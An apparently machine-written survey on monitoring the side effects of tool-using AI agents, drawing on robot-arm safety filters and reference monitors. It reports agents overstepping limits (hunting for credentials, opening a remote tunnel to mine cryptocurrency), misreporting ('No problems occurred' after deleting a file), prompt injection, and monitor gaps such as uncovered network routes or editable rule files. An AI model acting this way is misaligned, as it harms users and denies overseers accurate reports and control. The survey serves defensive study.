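# Monitoring the side effects of tool-using AI agents beyond their stated task

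## The effects an agent has beyond its task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. It acts through software tools, which let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send email. Many agents write and repair code on a developer's own computer, while others handle calendars, customer tickets or cloud servers. An agent usually does more than its task calls for. It may install software, leave a program running, or copy data into a folder that nobody is likely to check. Researchers call these changes side effects. Monitoring them means observing what the agent did to the machine and to every account it could reach, whether or not the task description mentions it.

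Monitoring an agent's side effects combines two older subjects. Computer security has long dealt with programs that have more access than they need. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have studied machines that damage something else while reaching a goal.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request, called a tool call, to use one. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request.

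Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

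The user mostly sees the message at the end, but Bolin points out that an agent's output also includes the changes its tool calls have made to the computer. The message is not a reliable account of those changes. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

An agent can also disclose a file's contents just by reading it, even though nothing on the disk changes. Whatever a tool returns goes into the next prompt, and Codex sends its prompts over the network to the server that runs the model. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password normally leaves the machine with the next request.

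Tools also differ in how much a single call can do. A harness usually has built-in tools for common operations such as reading or editing a file. The harness implements these tools, so the effects of each call are predictable. It also has a shell tool, which passes a typed command to the operating system and can start any program on the computer. A single command to build a project may run scripts from other people's code, and neither the user nor the model is shown which files those scripts read or changed.

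### An invented case, and the terms it needs

Suppose a company's billing code has a test that compares a computed invoice with the correct total, and the test fails. A developer asks an agent to make it pass. The agent does eight things:

1. It edits the invoice code so that the total comes out right.
2. It installs a software package for every project on the machine, not just for this one.
3. It starts a test database and leaves it running.
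4. It reads a cloud token from a settings file.
5. It uses the token to download customer records, so as to try the code on real invoices.
6. It leaves the records in a temporary folder.
7. It writes a note that later sessions will load.
8. It schedules the test to run again every night.

To score the run, a program copies the edited invoice code to a clean machine with its own packages and database. It runs the test there and records a pass or fail, so the score reflects only step 1.

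The objective is what the user asks the agent to achieve, or what a scorer rewards, which here is a passing test. A side effect is a change or disclosure that the agent causes and that the objective does not refer to, whether harmful or not. The nightly rerun and the customer records are both side effects, though the developer might be glad of the first and appalled by the second. The footprint is wider and includes everything the agent reads, changes, starts or uses while working, even if it continues afterwards. It therefore contains the source files that the agent only read, as well as the database that is still running the next morning.

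A channel is a route by which the agent affects the world. The note in step 7 goes through the file system, and the download in step 5 goes through a network connection. The download also requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. The database in step 3 is a process, or running program, and processes can start other processes.

The number of ways an agent can cause side effects depends on its environment. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of coding tasks, lists four parts of the environment: the file system, the table of running processes, the network connections, and the stored versions of the code. This list suits one developer's machine but does not cover what happens inside a remote service once a connection is open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description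 of how its models should behave, gives a broader range of examples. They include spending money, sending email, making web requests that contain sensitive data, expanding permissions, and delegating work to a second agent, which may have side effects of its own. It also notes that generating text uses up the user's time and money. By that standard, every agent has side effects, and the practical question is which of them somebody needs to know about.

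### Why the objective leaves most of the footprint out

An objective usually names an end state, and many different paths lead there. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendar and ticket work, puts this in a formula. Let τ be the sequence of tool calls in a run, ŝ the state of the environment once those calls have taken effect, and G a list of conditions on that state. The run reaches its goal when every condition holds:

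Goal(τ) = g₁(ŝ) ∧ g₂(ŝ) ∧ … ∧ gₙ(ŝ)

An agent can change anything that no condition examines without affecting the result. If a user wants one meeting in a weekly series cancelled, a condition that checks only that meeting is met whether the agent cancels just that meeting or the whole series. The benchmark therefore also compares each change the agent made with a list of changes the user had permitted. This second check ignores reads, so in the invoice case it would detect the copied customer records but not the reading of the token.

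Widely used scores of coding ability work much like the invoice score. In *SWE-bench* (2023), a model is given a real bug report and must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The evaluation discards any other file changes, restores the project's original version, applies the tests and then the patch, and runs the tests. The outcome depends on two lists of tests, those that failed before and should now pass and those that passed before and should still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) used the same official procedure and criterion.

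The objective covers one kind of collateral harm, breaking code that used to work, because it includes the list of tests that must keep passing. Scoring uses only the patch, applied to a clean copy, which makes scores comparable between models but leaves out everything else the agent changed. A high score therefore gives no information about what the agent did to the machine it worked on.

The developer could add requirements to the objective, such as that the agent must install nothing globally and must shut down any database it starts. But each requirement covers only an effect that someone anticipated, and developers are unlikely to anticipate effects like the token in the settings file.

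### The problem in 2016, and what has changed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this problem "negative side effects" and illustrates it with an imaginary robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment thus leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, and the agent may cause major disruption there for even a tiny advantage on the task.

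"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that side effects can be expected to be harmful more often than not, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want. The argument also applies well to a working computer, where someone chose most of the settings on purpose.

A general penalty on change is hard to write, as the proposed remedies show. The simplest version penalises the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the present state and the starting state. An agent under that penalty would resist all change, including change other people make, so on a shared machine it would have a reason to undo a colleague's edits. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. But passivity is not always harmless or easy to define, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying something heavy. Both versions also depend on how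 distance is measured, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests penalising an agent's influence, meaning its capacity to cause side effects, as well as the effects themselves. One would rather a robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. An agent that holds a cloud token poses a similar risk, even if it never intends to use the token. The paper also notes a problem with a standard measure of influence, which counts how many distinct outcomes an agent can select. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses scores only one bit. The same problem applies to tool calls, since the length of a command doesn't indicate how much it destroys.

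Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, shifted the focus from the agent's objective to its model of its environment. They argued that any such model is incomplete because no modelling technique fully captures a complex real setting. An agent could therefore do damage even if its objective took full account of side effects. For example, the invoice agent's model may omit the fact that another project on the machine relies on an older version of the package the agent has just replaced.

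The work above concerns agents with a limited set of actions in a bounded world. An agent with a shell can run any program the user could run, with the user's privileges, and accounts let it act outside any bounded environment. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how an agent inherits "ambient authority" from the place where it runs: keys stored in the environment, access to internal services, and permission to start automated jobs. Nobody granted these for the task. An agent in a restricted container can trigger a deployment job that runs elsewhere with wider powers than the agent has. The agent's changes to files, databases and configurations also last after its run has ended.

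An agent can also lose a user's instructions during a long session. A model can process only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which this removed a user's instruction from the agent's working text. They note that a better model alone would not solve the problem, because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives.

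Language models have one advantage over the 2016 robot, which needed a mathematical penalty because it had no information about the value of a vase. They have learned about such things from text, so OpenAI can instruct its models in ordinary English to minimise side effects, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and make backups before taking steps that are not. These instructions help only as far as the model follows them, and in the office benchmark about one successful run in eight still included a change the user had not authorised.

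### Three causes of harm

The download of customer records in step 5 has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have made an honest error, believing that the token belonged to a test account with made-up customers. It may have overreached while trying to help, fetching records it understood were real because real invoices would make a better check. Or it may have been manipulated from outside, by a sentence in a file in the newly installed package that told any AI agent reading it to fetch the records. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

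Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws the same distinctions from the company's own log of incidents. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by assuming that a shared resource is set aside for testing. In what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not approve. One agent hit a login failure partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking. Anthropic says such behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like sensible problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning.

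Anthropic lists a fourth possibility, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. Some behaviour is hard to classify under any scheme. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that, during training, an agent opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood its task or overstepped it. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and treats this as a misunderstanding. It could equally be described as an assistant that understood the request and went too far. The deleted files do not show which description is right, because that depends on how the agent interpreted the request. A monitor that records effects can raise an alarm without settling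 this, but the right fix depends on the cause. An agent that mistook a live account for a test account needs better information, while one that knew the difference needs a firmer limit.

Honest error and overreach are the main concern in monitoring side effects, because they arise on ordinary tasks without an attacker. They also seem to be more common than attacks. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, and traced 130 at least partly to a wrong action by the model. In these cases the model pursued the wrong goal, widened the scope of the request, or handled a tool clumsily. Prompt injection played a part in 21 reports. However, people only report harm they have noticed, and a stolen credential often goes unnoticed, so the true share of attacks is probably larger.

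Manipulation is also harder for a monitor to detect than mistakes or overreach. An attacker can choose a channel that nobody is watching, while an agent that blunders or oversteps leaves traces wherever its work happened to take it.

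## How robot safety went from guarding the gripper to guarding the whole arm

A robot arm's task on a cluttered table involves one or two objects, but the arm can knock over any of the others on the way. No attacker is involved, and researchers can measure in millimetres how far each object moved. Robotics therefore offers a clear test of what a safety mechanism misses when it guards only the part of a machine that performs the task.

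### A command for the gripper moves the whole arm

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. It learns from recordings of people steering a robot through similar tasks. Each output usually consists of seven numbers. Three give the distance the gripper should move, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes it. The command specifies only the motion of the gripper, which is the arm's end effector. A separate controller turns the joints to produce that motion, and the wrist, forearm, elbow and any object in the gripper sweep through whatever space this requires.

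*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches for a dish and knocks over a glass with its forearm. In Agarwal's simulations, π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, completed the task in 62.93% of episodes and disturbed a nearby hazard in 65.62%. It completed the task without disturbing the hazard in only 29.35%, so it disturbed the hazard in more than half of its successful episodes.

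More careful training helps but still leaves many safety violations. In *CarryOn* (2026), a version of π0.5 trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations still had safety violations in 52.6% of episodes. A safety filter instead leaves the policy as it is, checks each command just before the robot carries it out, and changes the command if it would lead to a collision.

Collision avoidance for whole arms is much older than these policies. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 paper on steering an arm around moving obstacles. Another early method, the artificial potential field, pushes the arm away from obstacles with imaginary repulsive forces. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) reports that the method can make an arm oscillate or get stuck. The paper's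 controller enforced 168 safety conditions at once on a simulated arm, more than 1,000 times a second.

The recent shift happened in safety filters added to learned policies. These filters usually have to use camera images to locate obstacles and identify which objects the robot is supposed to touch. The first ones protected only the gripper, and later ones also protected the rest of the arm.

### The filter, step by step

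Let x be the state of the robot and u the command. The designer chooses a function h(x) that measures how safe the state is, such as the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, less any margin. The safe set contains every state in which h is not negative:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

The filter needs to know how a command affects h. Robot models commonly take the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without any command and g describes what the command adds. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

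ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u]

A filter that waited until h reached zero would act too late. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = 10h, with h in metres and time in seconds. A gap of 10 cm can then close at up to 1 metre per second and a gap of 1 cm at up to 10 cm per second, while a gap of zero cannot close any further. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−10t), so a robot that starts in the safe set, where h is at least zero, stays in it as long as the model is right and every command meets the condition. If some available command always meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

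Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from a cup, and the policy commands it to move at 30 cm per second towards the cup and 10 cm per second sideways. The condition limits the approach to 20 cm per second, so the filter reduces it to that speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

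### From the gripper command to the links

The same condition can protect the forearm, but the filter first has to predict how the forearm will move. The Jacobian, a matrix that depends on the current joint angles q, converts joint speeds q̇ into the velocity of a chosen part of the arm. With Jₑ for the gripper and Jₖ for link k,

u = Jₑ(q)q̇ and vₖ = Jₖ(q)q̇

The filter knows u and needs vₖ. It therefore works backwards from the gripper's motion to the joint speeds, using a generalised inverse Jₑ⁺, and then forwards to the link:

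vₖ = Jₖ(q)Jₑ⁺(q)u = Gₖ(q)u

Take a flat arm with two half-metre segments, the upper arm pointing straight up and the forearm pointing straight ahead. To move the gripper forward at 10 cm per second, the shoulder tips forward while the elbow joint turns the other way to keep the forearm level. The elbow therefore also moves forward at 10 cm per second. To lift the gripper at the same speed, only the elbow joint turns, and the elbow stays where it is. With forward motion listed first and upward motion second, the matrix for the elbow is

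G = [1 0; 0 0]

If a glass stands 1 cm in front of the elbow, the barrier condition limits the elbow's forward speed to 10 cm per second. This also limits the gripper's forward speed, even though the gripper is half a metre ahead with nothing in front of it. A filter that guards only the gripper would let the arm hit the glass.

Each guarded part gets its own function hₖ and its own condition, ∇hₖ · Gₖ(q)u + α(hₖ) ≥ 0. All the conditions can go into one quadratic program.

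The prediction is only approximate on an arm with seven joints, because six numbers are enough to specify the gripper's position and orientation. The arm can therefore move while the gripper stays still, just as a person can move an elbow while keeping a hand flat on a table. Agarwal's filter assumes that the joints move as little as possible, but the simulation's controller may move them differently, so the link's motion can differ from the prediction. Morton and Pavone avoid this by filtering the joint commands, which determine the motion of every link.

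### AEGIS guards one ellipsoid against one obstacle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe their filter, AEGIS, as the first to apply control barrier functions to a vision-language-action policy. A model that interprets images identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras convert it into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and places another ellipsoid of fixed size around the gripper. It keeps a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid and defines h as the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids.

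Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The theorem covers neither a second obstacle nor the forearm, and they acknowledge that other links of the arm may collide. Its assumptions can also fail. AEGIS removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud before fitting the ellipsoid, which can leave part of a real object outside. Hu and colleagues list overly aggressive filtering and misidentified obstacles among the causes of the remaining collisions.

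AEGIS's developers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built from 16 tabletop tasks. In half of the scenes an obstacle stands near the target object, and in the other half it stands in the robot's path. Over 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because collisions had often knocked over objects that then hid the target. The filter itself took about a third of a millisecond per step. Guarding only the gripper prevented most collisions, but about three in ten episodes still included one.

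Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, widened the set of obstacles to include every object except the current target. Their filter tracks each obstacle as it moves. It still represents the robot as a single ellipsoid around the gripper, and they state that they do not consider other parts of the arm.

### What each extension of coverage adds

A filter's coverage can be incomplete in two ways, by leaving out obstacles or by leaving out parts of the robot. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, tested both. WBAG, short for whole-body and attached geometry, describes every moving link, every obstacle and any held object by a smooth function that gives the distance from a point to the object's surface. It combines the gaps between an obstacle and all the guarded parts b into one number:

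H = −(1/β) ln Σ_b e^(−βh_b)

H is never larger than the smallest gap, so keeping H at or above zero keeps every gap at or above zero too. This makes the formula conservative. With the setting Zhen and colleagues used (β = 100 per metre), ten parts equally close to an obstacle would make H smaller than the true gap by ln(10)/100 metres, or 2.3 cm.

Each version of the filter ran on SafeLIBERO with the same π0.5 policy and starting positions. Scene safety is the share of episodes in which no object outside the task moved more than 10 mm. Safe success is the share in which the robot also finished the task. Unsafe success is the share in which it finished the task but disturbed an object outside it.

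| Guarded part of the robot | Guarded against | Scene safety | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21.25% | 19.00% | 39.56% |
| Gripper (AEGIS) | One obstacle | 70.87% | 51.06% | 11.25% |
| Gripper, with a newer image model | One obstacle | 72.94% | 55.56% | 8.13% |
| Gripper, with a newer image model | All objects outside the task | 82.75% | 46.25% | 4.31% |
| Gripper and held object | All objects outside the task | 68.40% | 46.96% | 17.58% |
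| Whole arm, without held object | All objects outside the task | 77.50% | 46.31% | 14.69% |
| Whole arm and held object | All objects outside the task | 97.38% | 59.38% | 0.68% |

Guarding against all objects instead of one raised scene safety by about ten percentage points but reduced safe success from 55.56% to 46.25%, because the robot finished fewer tasks. A monitor that covers more obstacles with a crude model of the robot can therefore prevent more damage and still make the robot less useful. The full version of WBAG raised safe success to 59.38%.

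The last three rows give the most direct comparison of the robot's parts because they use the same perception and the same kind of geometry. Leaving the rest of the arm out of the full version lowered scene safety by 29 points, and leaving out the held object lowered it by 20. Both partial versions did worse than the simple gripper ellipsoid that guarded against all objects, probably because the ellipsoid is large. Zhen and colleagues stretched it for tall items such as milk cartons, so it already covered part of whatever the gripper held. The partial versions of WBAG follow the true shapes closely, so they give no accidental protection to the parts they leave out.

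On tasks that varied the goal, the full version, WBAG, did worse than the gripper filter with one obstacle, achieving 58.00% safe success against 76.75%. Two of the overall scene-safety figures, for the unfiltered policy and for the gripper with its held object, differ by up to about two points from the average of the four task groups, which is too little to change the order of the results.

In the experiment, the simulator supplied each filter with the objects the task required the robot to touch. A robot in a kitchen would have to infer these and could make mistakes. The wider coverage also takes longer to compute. WBAG took 26.76 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 15.43 milliseconds for a request to the policy itself.

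### How much the rest of the arm matters

Agarwal's study estimates a smaller benefit from guarding the arm as well as the gripper. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, three of them along the forearm. With perception and control unchanged, extending the guard from the gripper to these links reduced collisions with a stationary obstacle from 31.31% of episodes to 25.19%. With exact knowledge of the obstacle, they fell from 21.94% to 14.44%. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, so the filter cannot detect collisions there.

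*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used three simulated tasks to compare a gripper-only version of AEGIS with one that also guards the arm. In a cube-stacking task, also guarding the arm reduced the collision rate with stationary obstacles from 45.1% to 37.5%, and with moving ones from 22.4% to 16.3%. In the other two tasks, the difference was less than one percentage point either way.

The benefit of a forearm guard evidently depends on where the obstacles are, since it prevents nothing when only the gripper comes near them. Agarwal also counted disturbances of one designated hazard, while Zhen and colleagues counted every object outside the task, so more of the arm's collisions could count. A small average benefit on one benchmark does not show that the arm can safely go unguarded elsewhere.

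A guard built from many shapes to cover the whole arm can protect less than a guard with one shape if it leaves a gap in an important place. Agarwal also ran Morton and Pavone's controller, which represents the arm as a set of spheres, on the same benchmark. The arm collided in 66.88% of episodes with a stationary obstacle, compared with 30.75% for AEGIS with its single ellipsoid. Agarwal used the published spheres and settings without tuning them, and the spheres end short of the open fingertips, so the result doesn't show that the underlying method is worse.

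A filter also has to update its estimate of where hazards are. In one of Agarwal's tests, the hazard moved 30 cm during the episode. The filter collided in 30.29% of episodes when it relied on the hazard's initial position, compared with 22.44% when it tracked the hazard by camera. In six of the 624 episodes, the image model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded against a different object.

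### When no safe command exists

Each added condition rules out some commands. If an object stands on each side of the arm and another approaches from the front, the conditions may conflict, leaving the quadratic program with no solution. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command and logs that it did so, which leaves the robot unprotected when it has the least room to move. Park and colleagues instead specify an emergency stop, which keeps the robot from driving into an obstacle, but a moving obstacle can still hit it.

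Zhen and colleagues relax the conditions by replacing the zero on the right-hand side of the barrier condition with −δ, where δ ≥ 0 measures the shortfall, and adding a heavy penalty on δ² to the program. The filter then returns the command with the lowest combined penalty for violating the conditions and departing from the policy's request. Morton and Pavone say that this technique usually gives reasonable results but no longer guarantees safety. A proof that assumes δ = 0 does not apply to steps where δ is positive.

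Even a successful correction can disrupt the task. Policies often plan several movements at once, and the later ones depend on the robot having carried out the earlier ones. A detour also takes the robot to positions that were rare in its training. Hu and colleagues saw this when AEGIS lifted the gripper unusually high to clear an obstacle and the policy then behaved erratically. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with the five-ellipsoid guard.

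Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by changing the demonstrations. They keep the number of demonstrations fixed but have people complete the task along varied paths, so the policy sees more of the places a filter might push it. In tests on a real arm, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% with ordinary demonstrations to as much as 90% with varied ones. The filter still provides the protection, and the varied demonstrations help the policy continue after a correction.

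### Guarding a surface with a finite number of points

Ellipsoids and spheres are not guaranteed to cover the whole robot. Another approach checks points on the robot's surface, but a computer can check only finitely many points, and keeping those safe does not by itself protect the surface between them.

Wilkinson and colleagues close this gap in their 2026 paper on full-body safety. They choose sample points so that every point on the surface is less than a distance e from some sample. They then shrink the free space to the locations that are at least e from every obstacle. If all the samples lie in the shrunken free space, the whole surface lies in the original free space.

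This holds because the samples are chosen so that every point p on the surface is less than e away from some sample y. Since y is in the shrunken free space, everything within e of y, including p, is free of obstacles. The argument works for any shape of robot or obstacle, at every moment when the samples satisfy the condition.

With e = 2 cm, the filter keeps every sample at least 2 cm from all obstacles, so a surface point 1.9 cm from its nearest sample has at least 1 mm of clearance. This margin also keeps the robot out of some gaps it would physically fit through. For example, a forearm 10 cm thick would need an opening of about 14 cm if there are samples on both sides.

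Finer sampling reduces this waste but requires more points. On a seven-joint arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used 30 points at a spacing of 10 cm and 121 at 5 cm. Because the points cover a surface, halving the spacing roughly quadruples their number, so a spacing of 2 cm would need about 750. At spacings of 20 cm or more, the margin around obstacles grew so large that the program sometimes had no solution.

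All the samples use the same function h, which Wilkinson and colleagues compute from a map of occupied and free space. They set h to zero on the edges of the obstacles and solve Poisson's equation in the free space between them:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0

The two-dimensional version describes a stretched sheet that is pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. The solution is positive in free space, and because it is smooth, the filter can calculate how h changes in any direction. One function covers the whole scene, however many obstacles it contains.

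Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, applied this method to vision-language-action policies. Computing h on a 1 cm grid is slow, taking about 262 milliseconds for a workspace 2.4 metres on each side. They therefore used a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace and a 1 cm grid only around the task, which reduced the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The guarantee depends on the map containing every obstacle. An object that no camera has seen counts as free space, so the sample points can pass through it while h stays positive. The arm's mechanics also limit the guarantee, because no command can move the fixed base out of the way of an approaching object, even if the base has many sample points.

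### Held objects have to join the guarded set

When a robot picks up a carton, the carton can collide with things too. Before the grasp, the filter doesn't count the carton as an obstacle, so that the gripper can approach it. After the grasp, the filter has to treat the carton as part of the robot. Otherwise it won't check the carton for collisions, and the carton can knock a cup off the table. The set of things to guard therefore has to grow during the task, much as the range of things the invoice agent could affect grew when it read the cloud token.

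VLPSA accounts for a held object by adding sample points around it. It encloses the object in a volume that moves with the gripper and spaces points on the volume's surface at least as closely as those on the arm. The covering argument then applies to the arm and object together. To allow for slipping, the designer estimates how far the object could shift in the gripper and enlarges the volume by that distance.

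Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter with and without these extra points on SafeLIBERO. Without them, the robot avoided collisions in 76.7% of episodes, only slightly more than the 73.0% for AEGIS. With them, it avoided collisions in 91.2%. On this benchmark, at least, most of the advantage over a gripper-only filter came from accounting for the held object. AEGIS completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%, but the two completed tasks without a collision at similar rates.

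WBAG's safety guarantee may not carry over when the robot grasps an object. Let C₀ be the set of robot positions that are safe before the grasp, and C₁ the set that are safe once the held object counts as part of the robot. Zhen and colleagues prove that WBAG's ideal filter keeps the robot in C₀ before the grasp, and in C₁ afterwards if it starts there. But C₁ has additional conditions, so a robot in C₀ at the moment of grasping may be outside C₁, and the second guarantee would then not apply.

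Suppose a carton stands 5 mm from a cup, and the filter requires a gap of 10 mm. The gripper can approach and close around the carton without violating any condition, because the filter does not yet treat the carton as part of the robot. Once it does, the gap is already too small, although nothing has moved. WBAG also confirms a grasp only after the gripper has been closed near the target for several steps in a row, so the carton may start to move before the filter includes it.

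VLPSA has the same difficulty. Its proof assumes that the held object starts clear of every obstacle, but an object picked up from a table starts in contact with the table. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the barrier condition still helps when this assumption is false. If h is negative, then −α(h) is positive, so h must increase until the object is clear. The filter therefore moves the object back towards safety, but it cannot guarantee safety in the meantime.

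### Comparing collision rates between studies

Several of these studies use SafeLIBERO but define collisions differently. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, using each study's own definition.

| Study | What counts as a collision | No filter | AEGIS | Widest guard tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | The designated obstacle shifts more than 1 mm | 83.44% | 30.75% | 25.19% |
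| Zhen and colleagues | Any object outside the task shifts more than 10 mm | 78.75% | 29.13% | 2.62% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, VLPSA | Visible shapes overlap, or an obstacle shifts without recorded contact | 76.9% | 27.0% | 8.8% |

The last column does not show that WBAG is safer than VLPSA. Zhen and colleagues count a 5 mm nudge as safe, but the same contact may count as a collision in the VLPSA study. The two studies also gave their filters different information and ran them under different conditions, and neither tested the other's system.

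Comparisons within a study are more reliable. When Agarwal recalculated the results with a threshold of 10 mm instead of 1 mm, the advantage of guarding the wrist and forearm shrank only from 6.12 to 5.12 percentage points. Wilkinson and colleagues found that all their statistically clear differences remained with a 1 mm threshold.

The simulator also produces false alarms, because it calculates contact using simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects. When Wilkinson and colleagues checked the recorded collisions, 89% were real overlaps under the unfiltered policy, but only 41% were under VLPSA. Tests on real arms avoid this problem but have been small. In Agarwal's test, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

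## What complete coverage requires of a software agent

Robot filters became safer as their designers extended coverage from the gripper to the rest of the arm and to whatever the gripper held. A software agent has rough counterparts to all three.

| Robot arm | Software agent | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper, which performs the task | Final output, which the user or scorer checks | The edited invoice code |
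| Links, which move to bring the gripper into place | Intermediate tool calls and the processes they start | The package installation and the test database |
| Held object, which extends what the arm can hit | Credentials and programs picked up on the way | The cloud token and the new package |
| Moving hazard | An environment that other people and programs change | A colleague's project that starts to rely on the old package during the session |

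A test that examines only the invoice code is like a filter that guards a robot's gripper but not the object it holds. The software agent's equivalent of the held object is the cloud account, which a monitor has to cover as soon as the agent reads the token, before it sends any requests.

### Where the comparison fails

Wilkinson and colleagues could protect a whole arm by checking a finite number of points, because every other point on the surface lay within a known distance of one of them. The same approach doesn't work for software effects, which have no shape known in advance and no measure of distance.

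Unlike a robot arm, which keeps the same links throughout a task, a software agent can install or write new programs, each of which can act in ways the original list of parts did not cover.

Similar commands can also have very different effects. A command to delete "build/old" removes one subfolder. With a stray space, "build /old", it removes the entire build folder and a different folder at the top of the disk. Likewise, a monitor that catches actions on one route may still miss them on another. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) ran 15 fixed actions past several monitoring systems and used a separate sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to establish what had happened. One system, ActPlane, checked one of the two direct network actions but missed the other, a message sent over UDP, a common internet protocol, because it had no check at that point.

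An agent can also produce the same effect by several routes. The invoice agent could change a file with the harness's editing tool, a shell command, or a script that runs overnight. *Metis* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, notes that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, and concludes that a permission check must report which routes it covers.

Finally, a filter can slow a robot down as it approaches a cup because the distance between them shrinks continuously. An email is either sent or unsent, and no quantity like h shrinks as the agent gets closer to sending it.

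A monitor therefore has to sit at a point that every route passes through, or someone has to list all the routes, because the monitor cannot sample a few and infer the rest. Computer scientists worked out in the early 1970s what this involves.

### A check that every access must pass

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The study assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. An agent with a shell can do much the same things, even if it isn't malicious.

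Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

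- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must "always be invoked", with no access that goes around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and it mostly ran with that limit switched off, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a checking mechanism, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely and several successful break-ins had shown that it could not protect itself.

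Many safeguards for agents cannot support a claim that they cover every effect, though they may still prevent a lot of harm. A permission check in the harness examines the command the agent submits, but not the files that the resulting program opens. If the harness keeps its rules in a file the agent can edit, the agent can tamper with the check. A second language model that judges each action is far too large for anyone to verify completely.

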